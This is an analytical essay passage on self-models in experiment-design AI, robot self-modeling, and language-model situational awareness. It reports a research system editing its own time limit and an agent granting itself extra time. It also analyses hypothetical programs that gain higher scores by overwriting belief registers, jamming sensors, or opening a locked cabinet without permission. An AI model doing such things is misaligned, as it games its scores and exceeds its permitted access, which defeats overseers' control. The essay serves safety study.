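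But calibrating isn't always best. If the test takes as long as an assay, the designer could instead run the assay twice on the same doubtful reader, which gains 0.461 bits. Two readings also provide some information about the reader, since a disagreement raises the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.41. Calibration is the better choice if there is only enough material for one assay, or if the laboratory can replace a faulty reader.

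| Plan | Expected gain about A or B (bits) |
|---|---|
| One assay, reader in doubt | 0.320 |
| Calibration, then one assay | 0.425 |
| Two assays, reader in doubt | 0.461 |
| Calibration, replacement if faulty, then one assay | 0.531 |

When the model includes r, a surprising result also raises the designer's probability that the reader is faulty. If the designer gives A a probability of 0.9 and gets a negative reading, its probability of a fault again rises to 0.41, and its probability for A falls only to 0.66. If it fully trusted the reader, its probability for A would fall to 0.5.

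### Whether the reader is part of the experimenter

The calculation is the same whether the reader sits on a bench or is built into the computer that runs the designer. People don't have a fixed boundary between themselves and their equipment either. In the rubber hand illusion, someone strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time. Participants quickly start to treat the rubber hand as part of their body (*Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, 2020).

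Byrnes's definition of a self-unaware system allows the world model to have an entry for "reader 7", even if reader 7 is bolted to the machine, but not an entry that marks the reader as part of the system itself. Both entries lead to the same 0.425 bits, so a designer can doubt its equipment, test it and allow for its faults without marking the equipment as part of the system.

The designer's behavior depends more on what it is asked to learn. If its only target is θ, a greedy designer gives the calibration test a value of zero. If engineers tell it to reduce its uncertainty about everything in its model, r becomes a target too. The calibration test then yields 0.722 bits, while the assay yields 0.425 bits about the theory and the reader together, so the designer tests the reader first. If its model included hundreds of sensors and processors, such a designer might spend most of its time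 studying its own equipment. Its engineers could prevent this by limiting the target to chemistry while keeping the equipment in the model.

### A robot that experimented on its own body

A robot's body is also a kind of instrument, because what the robot learns by moving depends on how its body responds. In 2006, the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose program started with no information about how the robot's parts were connected. The robot had eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured how far its main body tilted. In the notation used for the assays, θ was the layout of the body, d was a set of target angles for the motors, and y was the resulting tilt.

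The program worked as follows:

1. The robot made a random movement and recorded the tilt.
2. The program searched for 15 candidate models of the body that could explain all the records so far.
3. It simulated many possible movements on each candidate and picked the one on which the candidates disagreed most about the tilt.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program went back to step 2.
5. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate model, used it to work out a way of walking in simulation, and had the robot walk that way.

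The third step resembles the method of Houlsby and colleagues, which also looks for disagreement among hypotheses. Each candidate body predicted one definite tilt, so disagreement between candidates reflected ignorance about the body rather than noise.

The researchers compared this program with two others that made random movements. One made all 16 movements before it started modeling, and the other alternated between moving and modeling. Each program ran 30 times before the robot was damaged and 30 times after, with about the same amount of computation. The damage removed the lower part of one leg, leaving that leg 9.7 centimeters long.

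| | Random movements, then modeling | Random movements alternating with modeling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage (cm) | 9.62 | 9.70 | 7.31 |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length (cm) | 5.60 | 4.55 | 2.17 |

With only 30 runs each, the difference in the first row could be due to chance. The differences in error are larger relative to the variation between runs, so they are better evidence that choosing movements helped.

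Using the best model from the 30 runs, the robot moved forward consistently, though not always as far as the model predicted. After the damage, its program inferred that the leg was shorter and found a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. The program started from the best earlier model and could change only the sizes of the limbs, so it did not have to infer the whole layout again.

One aim was to keep the number of movements low. Earlier robots recovered from damage by trial and error, and Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't make hundreds of thousands of attempts because it might "damage itself further or fall off a cliff". Unlike a chemist running an assay, a robot that tests its own body may break it. For this reason, *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses no specially chosen test movements. The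 damaged robot walks with its usual gait, and the program infers from a motion sensor which limbs the robot has lost.

A robot can also recover from damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modeling with methods that adjust the robot's control directly until it moves well again. Those methods often rely on the damaged robot behaving much like the simulated one, whereas self-modeling can handle larger changes.

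### Newer robot self-models

Robot movements are still chosen for the information they provide. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robot Kinematic Calibration* (Daş, Touma and Burdick, 2024) treats errors in a robot arm's geometry as unknowns and uses a camera to measure where the end of the arm actually is. The researchers tested the method on a NASA testbed for a lander meant for ocean worlds.

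In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) estimate a legged robot's mass, balance and motor strength. The robot first makes movements that the engineers picked by hand, which provide a rough estimate. The program then searches for commands that maximize Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the resulting motion depends on the unknown quantities. This calculation requires the true values, so the program substitutes its rough estimates. It sends its commands through a controller that can already walk, because a policy trained directly for exploration can make a legged robot move erratically. The full method did 42 to 63 percent better than the alternatives on various movement tasks, but that improvement also reflects parts of the method other than the choice of movements.

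Other recent self-models rely on large datasets instead of well-chosen experiments. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, had a small robot arm move through its whole range in front of a single camera and collected 12,000 images. A neural network trained on these images learned which points in space the arm occupies for any set of joint angles. When the researchers swapped one part for a bent one, the camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, and retraining on new images corrected the model. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) also used random movements and reported recovery from damage such as a broken motor.

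A self-model learned this way depends on the camera, just as beliefs about A and B depend on the reader. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and image noise considerably worsened existing systems' models of their own shape, their planning and their recovery from damage. Cleaning up the images restored performance to near normal.

Most of these systems also assume that the body to model has already been identified in the image, as *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes of earlier work. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. Their program learns which visible body matches the robot's joint angles at a given moment. It picked the right body in 99.5 percent of simulated test scenes with an identical second robot, while GPT-5.5, given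 the same image and angles, was right in 62 percent. The program then used its selections to learn a three-dimensional model of the body. When the researchers deliberately made half the selections wrong, the overlap between the modeled body and the real one fell from 0.90 to 0.11.

In all of this work, the self-model describes a body. Its unknowns are lengths, masses, motor strengths and shapes, and an engineer could have the same model of the same robot. The 15 candidates in Bongard's program were its beliefs about the body, but none described a program that had beliefs. A model like this helps a robot predict where its arm will go, but not what a person will do after reading its report, and it contains nothing about whether anyone is training or testing the robot. Whether the robot would recognize the modeled body as its own is a separate question.

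### Computational uncertainty

A designer can also be unsure of a result because it hasn't finished computing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses this problem for Scientist AI, where computing exact probabilities would require summing over far too many possible explanations. A neural network would estimate the probabilities instead, and with limited training it could miss a good theory or get some of the theory's details wrong.

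The paper calls the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty" to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If the laboratory has run too few assays to decide between A and B, more computing won't help. If it has enough data but the network estimates the probability of A badly, further training on simulated examples can improve the estimate without another assay.

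To deal with this, the paper suggests putting a confidence interval around the network's probabilities. Suppose a guardrail, a program that screens proposed actions, blocks any action with more than a 1 percent probability of harm. If the network estimates 0.6 percent for an action but the interval goes up to 2 percent, a cautious guardrail blocks it. An interval is less helpful against a theory that the network has missed, because the network's output may not show that the theory exists. The paper recommends supplying all existing human theories as candidates, but notes that this can't guarantee that better ones will be discovered.

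The interval comes closer to a self-model than anything in the two-assay designer. That designer uses its 0.5 as if it were correct, whereas the interval accounts for how far the network's output may be from the correct probability. A system meant to have no situational awareness would then contain information about its own reliability, though only about how accurate some numbers are. A separate program could compute the interval and pass it to the guardrail without giving the network access to it.

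Computational uncertainty doesn't fit easily into the standard formula for expected information gain. Suppose a theory is a set of equations, and computing what they predict for an assay takes a day. An ideal Bayesian would expect to learn nothing from the calculation, because it would already know everything that follows from the equations. A real experimenter has to treat the result of its unfinished calculation as an unknown, much like an instrument reading.

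### Choosing what to compute

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to do. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, suggested in 1968 that a chess program could choose which lines to examine by how much each was expected to improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the following decades. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the computing.

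*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) treats each computation as an experiment. At every step, the program either runs another computation, which reduces its utility by a fixed amount, or stops and picks the option that looks best. In one example, the first option succeeds half the time. The second option's success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds, and the program can simulate that option any number of times.

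At the start, both options have an expected success rate of 0.5. A simulated success would raise the second option's expected rate to 0.556, and the program would choose it. A simulated failure would lower the second option's rate to 0.444, and the program would choose the first option, whose rate is still 0.5. The average of 0.556 and 0.5 is 0.528, so the simulation raises the expected success rate by 0.028, before subtracting anything for the computation it uses.

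Suppose the first simulation is a success. One more can't improve the decision, because even a failure would only make the two options equal again. But two failures in a row would make the program switch to the first option, so being able to run two more simulations adds 0.012 to the decision's expected value. If running each simulation reduces that value by 0.005, the program should continue, running the second of these only if the first fails. A program that values each simulation as if it were the last would stop here. Hay and colleagues show that such programs never compute when they shouldn't but often stop too early, a mistake similar to the greedy designer's.

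They also prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing the second option's true rate would be worth 0.083, so the program would run at most about 17 simulations on average. The number in a single case has no limit, because successes and failures can keep canceling out.

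Deciding what to compute also takes computation. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that several simple versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Real programs therefore use shortcuts. Hay and colleagues' shortcuts guided a Go-playing program better than an established family of methods did.

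To estimate the value of a computation, a program has to predict what the computation will return. In the example, this prediction follows from the program's beliefs about the second option and requires no information about the program itself. But when a chess program estimates whether another hour of search would change its move, the best evidence may be how often an extra hour changed its moves in the past. A program that learned from that record would have a self-model of its computing. Even this model could be limited to a few numbers, such as a 3 percent chance that one more hour changes the move.

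### Research systems and their own limits

*Learning to select computations* notes that the theory also assumes computations have no effects outside the program. That holds for a simulated chess game but not for an AI agent that operates a computer. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies metareasoning to such agents, points out that an agent may have to interact with the environment to get an observation, and that a tool may both return information and click on things.

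Deadlines raise a related problem. Hay and colleagues explain that a program can take a deadline into account by including the time in its state. The deadline is then a fact about the program's own run, and normally it is fixed. But suppose the program in their example is one success ahead, has no simulations left, and can take an action that extends the deadline. If the extension allowed two more simulations without any penalty, it would be worth 0.012, and the program would choose it. The whole value comes from choosing better between two options, so the program doesn't need any desire to survive or gain power.

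*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the best-known case of a research system trying to extend its own time limit. The system used language models to think up machine learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When some experiments ran too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in one case the system changed the limit from two hours to four. Its developers had allowed it to modify experiment code, and a human programmer might make the same change after seeing a timeout error. A system can therefore weaken a limit without modeling its own resources or calculating what more time would be worth, and the incident doesn't show that this one did either.

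A more recent case looks similar but was probably a record-keeping error, which is how Fujimura (2026) treats it in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. The study gave a coding agent 12 hours to choose a question, do the research and write a draft. Time the agent spent stopped by usage limits didn't count, so it could legitimately move its deadline after an interruption. In three of five runs, after the software had automatically shortened the record of its conversation, the agent mistook an old message telling it to resume for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. It noticed and reversed one of these extensions itself. It didn't need the extra time, since it finished every draft at least 17 minutes before the real deadline.

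In one development run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. These were close to the constraints in its instructions, and Fujimura suspects the agent was taking its topics from its working conditions. The instructions later included a rule against this.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent sometimes tried to train models on a login computer it shared with other users. The paper lists this with other ordinary failures, such as mistaking a waiting job for a running one, and reports that changing the instructions usually fixed them.

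Other systems are allowed to manage their own resources. In *Organon* (2026), an agent that directs a search for better solutions began to set the computing time for each attempt to extend an earlier solution. This ended a run of 35 attempts without improvement on one geometry problem. Agents in *EvalResearchBench* (2026) must build an evaluation that reproduces a benchmark's reference scores, and they decide how to divide their development budget between exploring, testing and revising. These agents need to know how much of a resource they have left and what using more of it would achieve, which is at least as much information as the 2024 system needed to edit its time limit.

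Removing that information would therefore make the permitted uses harder and might not prevent edits like the one in 2024. Engineers can instead keep the limit where the system can't change it. *EvalResearchBench* has a fixed deadline and separate budgets for the agent's own deliberation and for testing. Fujimura took all times from the records of a second agent that managed the runs, so the extra seconds in the research agent's own records didn't count.

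## Whether an experimenter would know that the machine it models is itself

A research system can have accurate records of a machine's deadline, error rates and unfinished computations without knowing that it is that machine. Byrnes's definition of a self-unaware system excludes only this self-locating knowledge. An experiment designer does not need such knowledge to choose between two assays, but a designer that also reads the news and logs its own outputs might work out which machine it is.

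### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went around the counter, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

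David Lewis took the point further the same year in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and he can't find out by learning more about the world, because he already knows every fact about it. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who learns that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself a property that the other god lacks.

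On Lewis's theory, believing theory A means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where A is true, so even the designer's 0.5 probability for A is a kind of self-ascription. This doesn't make every belief self-knowledge, because everything in such a world has that property, including the assays and the laboratory manager, so it can't help the designer tell itself apart from anything else.

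The supercomputer example in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* has the same structure as Perry's, since the system can know a great deal about the AI project in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. Byrnes compares this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In his view, no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective.

He expects the system's model of the machine in Mexico to be imperfect, because a perfect one would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. The model may be wrong about what the machine is doing at that moment. An experiment designer in this position could assign a probability of 0.7 to the machine in Mexico recommending the weak assay, when it is that machine and is recommending the strong one.

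Perry and Lewis support Byrnes on the logic. But Perry found out who the shopper was without being told, because he already knew which cart he was pushing. Whether a designer could do the same depends on whether it has anything that works like that knowledge.

Some dangers don't depend on whether a system discovers that it is modeling itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a predictive model may end up predicting the output of other AI systems without its users realizing it. If it accurately predicts and prints a manipulative answer, the users read that answer regardless of which machine the model took to be the source. Byrnes considers a version in which the oracle wrongly believes that the oracle in Mexico is manipulative, but he thinks such a specific error is very unlikely.

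### From matching records to a location

An argument that a designer with an epistemic self-model would eventually locate itself might go like this:

1. The designer keeps a record of the experiments it chose.
2. It sees results that follow from those choices.
3. Its world model includes a machine that chooses experiments and receives results.
4. It finds that this machine's history matches its own record.
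5. It concludes that the machine is itself.

The two-assay designer never reaches the third step, because its model contains only theories, assays and readings. So suppose a designer also has a broad world model, built from news and scientific publications. One version, Adviser, sends recommendations to people, who run the assays and send back the readings. The other, Controller, sends commands to a robotic laboratory.

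Adviser may not have the record that the first step requires. Its data contain entries such as "strong assay, positive", which show the assay that someone ran but not the one Adviser recommended. If the manager ignores a recommendation and runs the weak assay, the entry lists "weak assay", and Adviser can update correctly without knowing that the manager overruled it.

In practice, Controller needs a record of its own outputs because commands can fail. Suppose it orders the strong assay, but the robot jams and runs the weak one. If the reading is positive and Controller updates as if the strong assay had run, it will raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 0.6. To catch such errors, engineers would log each command separately from the assay that the robot ran. The command log records the program's own output, like the variable o in the earlier example of the distrustful manager.

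Adviser and Controller differ at the second step for the same reason. Adviser's readings follow from its recommendations, but nothing in its data represents this link. Controller can learn from its two logs that a command for the strong assay usually leads to a reading from the strong assay. Byrnes mentions that the human neocortex can learn about itself in a similar way, by controlling muscles and observing the consequences.

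The matching in the fourth step can be very easy. Suppose the designer has 40 readings from the strong assay, 36 positive and 4 negative, and reads the published records of 1,000 laboratories that ran the same assay 40 times. If A is true, the chance that another particular laboratory got the same readings in the same order is 0.9³⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 440,000. The chance that at least one of the other 999 did is about 0.2 percent. If one record matches, it almost certainly comes from the laboratory that supplied the designer's data.

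The choices are much weaker evidence, although the argument relies on them. Any competent designer at even odds would choose the strong assay over the weak one, so a matching choice is almost no evidence that the two machines are the same. Choices help only when they are hard to predict, for instance if Controller picks randomly between two equally good assays. Twenty such choices would match another machine's by chance about one time in a million.

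The argument fails for Adviser at the fifth step. The match identifies the laboratory that produced the readings. But a chemist who received an unlabeled data file could identify its source by the same method, and she wouldn't conclude that she was in that laboratory. Similarly, Adviser can learn that its data come from Mexico without inferring anything about its own location.

Controller can go further, because its log of commands is already marked as the output of this program. If the log matches the published commands of the machine in Mexico, Controller can mark that machine as its own. It could then use everything it has read about the machine to predict what its next command will do. The humanoid robots that found their own bodies on camera relied on a similar mark, since their programs received the joint angles as the robot's own. In both cases, the record had to be marked before matching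 could extend the mark to something in the world.

Engineers could test this by adding a report to the training data saying that the manager in Mexico usually runs whichever assay the machine there does not recommend. A program that then prints "weak" to get the strong assay run has connected the machine in Mexico with its own output. If it still prints "strong", it either hasn't made the connection or doesn't use it.

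Identical copies would limit what a program can learn by matching. If two copies of Controller in different countries receive the same data and give the same commands, then, like Lewis's two gods, neither can tell from its records which one it is. This ignorance would not protect anyone from them, though, since each copy could still predict what happens when both give the same command.

### Could anyone build a self-unaware learner?

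So far, engineers have decided what the designer records and marks as its own. Several commenters on Byrnes's post doubted that engineers would have this much control over a powerful learning system.

Byrnes gave three examples of self-unaware systems. The first was an imaginary computer of unlimited power running Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable rule that might have produced the data and favors the shorter ones. The second was a much larger descendant of the language model GPT-2, and the third was an algorithm loosely based on the neocortex. A commenter replied that the last two could well become self-aware, because the third sounded like a description of human beings, who are self-aware, and because a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world.

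The commenter regarded Solomonoff induction as a special case. The method considers only computable hypotheses but is not computable itself, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. Byrnes answered that a sense of self doesn't require an exact model. People have a sense of self without simulating themselves, and a system could believe that it was a predictive model running on some hardware. It could then look through the news for AI projects that might be running it. Such a system starts with a belief about itself and then looks for the machine, which reverses the order of the matching argument. Byrnes wanted to build world models that lack this belief about themselves.

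His answer weakened his own example, however. If a rough self-model is enough, Solomonoff induction isn't self-unaware just because it can't model itself exactly. He later added a correction to the post, saying that the imaginary computer selects an algorithm that predicts well, and that this algorithm is the one that has to be self-unaware. He now considered it "not so obvious" whether it was.

The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the problems of goal-seeking systems, but objected that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system will be one.

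Byrnes's most concrete reply was a construction that he called possible but not realistic. Engineers write down a vast collection of world models, which differ in what exists and how things affect one another. None of them has an entry for "me", "my knowledge" or "my actions". A separate controller runs each model forward, checks its prediction against the next bit of data, and gives more probability to the models that predicted well. At the end, the engineers keep the best model. Even if the data include people talking about the system, that model has no entry that the word "me" could attach to.

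The two-assay designer is a very small system of this kind. Its engineers wrote down both theories, and Bayes' rule only moves probability between them, so data cannot add an entry for the designer itself. The construction is therefore sound, but it does not scale. Nobody can write out all the entries in a model of the whole world, so engineers train neural networks instead. A network's concepts form during training, and a pattern of activity could function as the concept "me" without anyone having labeled it.

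Byrnes also hoped that a program could verify that variables in the world model never mix with variables that hold information about the system. He acknowledged that information could leak in through the hardware. In a race condition, for example, a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first, so the result contains information about the physical machine. He thought engineers could handle such leaks with ordinary security methods. That seems reasonable for hardware leaks, but those methods don't help with a concept of self that a network learns from its permitted data.

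### One model or two

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a prize for showing how knowing about itself could make a prediction machine go wrong. The machine, called the Predict-O-Matic, comes from a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. John_Maxwell expected that it might include itself in its world model, but only as one more thing that makes predictions. The machine would need extra code, giving it an "ego", to treat that thing as special.

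Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, who comments as evhub, argued that training would produce an ego without extra code. Machine learning tends to find simple models. If the data contain enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, it will hold the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of that machinery. A simpler predictor would use the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself, and Hubinger took this sharing to be the ego.

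John_Maxwell replied that a program doesn't understand its own code just by running it, any more than people understand neuroscience just by having brains. A model may easily predict its own predictions without being aware of itself as an entity. If you see two similar staplers, you can use what you know about one to predict how the other will behave without concluding that they are the same stapler. Hubinger was not convinced by this argument.

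The stapler reply seems right about identity. Suppose Adviser has to predict what the machine in Mexico will recommend. The simplest way is to run its own ranking routine on the Mexican laboratory's data, and it could do the same for an identical program in Norway. The shared routine would predict both machines well without identifying either as Adviser. But Hubinger's argument still matters, because a system that has merged the two models already has a detailed working model of the machine and needs to learn only the mark that connects the machine with its own outputs.

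Hubinger's argument also depends on the training data. A designer trained only on assay readings has no reason to model any designer, so it has no second copy to merge. The internet contains a lot of text about AI systems, which gives a system trained on it many reasons to model a designer.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that if a system's predictions affect the events used to score them in training, training will favor a model that correctly anticipates its own influence, because that model will score better. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if engineers trained the system only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it. Demski added that a predictor might become fairly good at predicting its own output, even if never perfect.

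Experiment designers fall between Finnveden's two cases. The network in Deep Adaptive Design learned from results that depended on its own choices, but those results all came from a simulator. It could therefore learn that one measurement makes another more useful without receiving data about a machine in the world. A network that kept learning in a real laboratory would also receive data about how its outputs affect the people and robots there.

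### Byrnes's later view

Byrnes changed his mind within weeks. In an August 2019 follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he called isolating the world model from information about itself "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also thought the isolation might make the world model worse, because it is useful for a system to know how it came to believe something.

The second point applies to experiment designers. Suppose a designer gives A a probability of 0.9 because of a single positive reading from reader 7. If reader 7 later proves faulty, the designer can withdraw that belief only if it stored the source along with the 0.9. The record has to link the probability to the reader, but it doesn't have to include which machine holds the probability, so excluding self-location would not by itself remove this ability.

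Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes described his use of "self-awareness" as his first and biggest mistake. He had really wanted to rule out computation that happens because of its expected effects outside the program. His example was a learner that predicts successive frames of data and, with each frame, must also guess its own neural activations from the frame before. It would probably get some patterns right and keep being surprised by others. The learner has a self-model in one sense, but it can treat its activations as one more thing to guess, without trying to change them to make the next guess easier.

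Byrnes admitted that a system might start to act on the outside world without anyone giving it information about that world. His example was people who believe they may be living in a computer simulation, a few of whom might try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right, the operators would see a program that had only ever modeled its own simulated world start trying to affect theirs. He had a hunch that this was less likely in a purely predictive learner, because nothing in its training rewards the step.

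The example of people who wonder whether they are in a simulation is limited evidence about systems that are unaware of themselves. These people already have a concept of themselves and of their own actions, and they extend it to a larger world. The example doesn't show that a system without such a concept would acquire one.

A commenter raised a different worry, that training might produce a model that plans in the real world because such a model is simpler, even if training never rewarded planning. Byrnes thought a model that couldn't plan in the real world would be simpler still and would predict just as well. Neither had measurements, and the answer may differ between kinds of learner.

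### Evidence from language models

Language models provide some evidence, since nobody writes their concepts by hand and their training data contain a lot about AI. If knowing what one knows leads to knowing one's circumstances, the two abilities should improve together as models become more capable, and training that strengthens one should usually strengthen the other.

Researchers often measure the first ability by calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 0.8. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose answers and then give the probability that each was true. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing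 one, and these predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but less reliable on new ones. Making such predictions is closer to having an epistemic self-model than judging a proposed answer is, because the model has to predict its own success rather than only give a probability for a statement about the world.

Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to test the second ability. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that situational awareness matters for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only because it is being trained or watched. Researchers had lacked a way to measure situational awareness and break it into components. The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, most of them multiple-choice, and the researchers tested 16 models.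 In one task, models wrote at length about themselves and their situation, and Claude 3 Opus guessed that it might be part of a study of self-awareness.

All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below a human baseline on some tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores. Models trained as chat assistants did better than their base models, though they did no better on tests of general knowledge.

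Training that teaches a model it is an AI assistant can improve its knowledge of its circumstances while making it worse at judging what it knows. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after this training on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The evidence for the two effects comes from separate studies of different models, and other training methods might preserve calibration. Even so, it weighs against the idea that the two abilities must improve together.

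Introspection is a more demanding form of self-knowledge than calibration. Perez, Turpin, Evans and coauthors (2024) define it as acquiring knowledge that originates in internal states rather than training data. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behavior. If the first model knew about itself only from such records, the second should have predicted it equally well. But Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

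Hubinger's shared machinery could explain this result. To predict its own answer, a model may partly work out the answer and then describe it. The questions use the word "you", but a model could do the same if asked about an unnamed model that happened to be itself. Introspection as Perez and colleagues define it therefore doesn't require a model to know where it is running or whether anyone is testing it.

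Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model's internal processing and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best-performing models, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the most favorable settings, and it rarely reported a thought when he had injected none. This is good evidence of some, though unreliable, access to internal states. The task does not require the model to know anything about its circumstances.

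In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of their circumstances by asking them to tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen case of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people given the same task scored 0.92. The people had no access to any model's internal states but could recognize a test from its wording and setup, and a language model could do the same without introspection.

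*Know Thyself?* (2025) is the closest match to the fourth step of the argument. Bai and colleagues asked ten models whether they or another model had written a text. Only four of the ten ever identified themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models strongly tended to credit texts to the GPT and Claude families. The result suggests that these models could not recognize themselves by comparing outputs, at least when the outputs were ordinary prose. Controller's task would be easier because it would have an exact log to compare.

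All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. None of the studies directly tests whether an epistemic self-model helps a system locate itself. To test this, researchers could train some copies of one model to judge and predict their own knowledge of chemistry, using no text about AI, and give other copies the same amount of ordinary chemistry training. If the first group then did better on questions about their own circumstances, that would be evidence that the self-model helps. The comparison would have to include base models not trained as assistants, because a chat model has already learned from its training that it is an AI.

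## How a stake in the results changes the risk

An assay designer that can identify which machine it is still needs an incentive to use that information. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can safely forecast the effects of its own outputs if training never rewards it for those effects. If they are right, the danger comes from what a system is scored on, and much less from its epistemic self-model. The assay designer is simple enough for engineers to test this claim, because they can change how it is scored without changing the information it has.

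### Two scores for learning

Suppose the program stores its probability for theory A in a memory register, and its model includes that register and a command that writes to it. Besides running an assay, the program can write a 1 into the register, which would make it certain of A.

Engineers might score the program by expected information gain, calculated from its current model. Writing a 1 provides no evidence about the theories, so its expected gain is 0. The program therefore runs the strong assay, which has an expected gain of 0.531 bits.

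Or they might score it by how much the entropy of the stored belief falls. Writing a 1 lowers that entropy from 1 bit to 0, while the strong assay lowers it by only 0.531 bits on average, so the program overwrites its own belief. The software that overreacted to the weak assay preferred that assay for a similar but milder reason.

The program has the same epistemic self-model under both scores. It predicts that the register will hold a 1 after the command and that A will still be true only half the time. This prediction leads to cheating only if the score rewards a certain belief whether or not it is true.

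The logarithmic score, which would have stopped the overreacting software, also prevents this cheating, as long as the program predicts that score using its current beliefs. Overwriting the register with 0.99 gives an average score of 0.5 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.01 = −3.33, compared with −1 for leaving it at 0.5. But if the program takes the probabilities for this average from the altered register, it calculates a score of −0.08, and overwriting appears to be a large improvement.

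So the self-model isn't enough to cause the cheating, though a program needs an entry for the register to plan the cheating. Trial and error could produce the same behavior without a plan, as in Byrnes's example of the bacteria. Removing the self-model prevents only planned cheating, but changing the score removes the reward for both kinds.

### Falsifying, corrupting and gaining access

A program rewarded for learning can also raise its score by corrupting the source of its data or by gaining more access, time or computation.

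Suppose the program can jam the reader so that it always prints "positive". A jammed reader gives the same result under both theories, so its expected information gain is 0. But if the program updates as though the reader still worked, two such readings raise the stored probability of A to 0.988 and lower the entropy by 0.905 bits. Two readings from a working reader lower it by only 0.742 bits on average, because they sometimes differ.

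The program might open a locked cabinet to gain access to a perfect assay. Opening the cabinet takes one turn and reveals nothing about the theories. The table shows what a program with two turns would expect from each plan.

| Plan | Expected information gain (bits) | Fall in stored entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the strong assay twice | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Write a 1 into the register | 0 | 1 |
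| Jam the reader, then take two readings | 0 | 0.905 |
| Open the cabinet, then run the perfect assay | 1 | 1 |

Expected information gain doesn't reward falsifying the belief or corrupting the source, but it does reward opening the cabinet, because doing so yields real information and a true belief. The formula has no term for who owns the cabinet or whether anyone gave permission.

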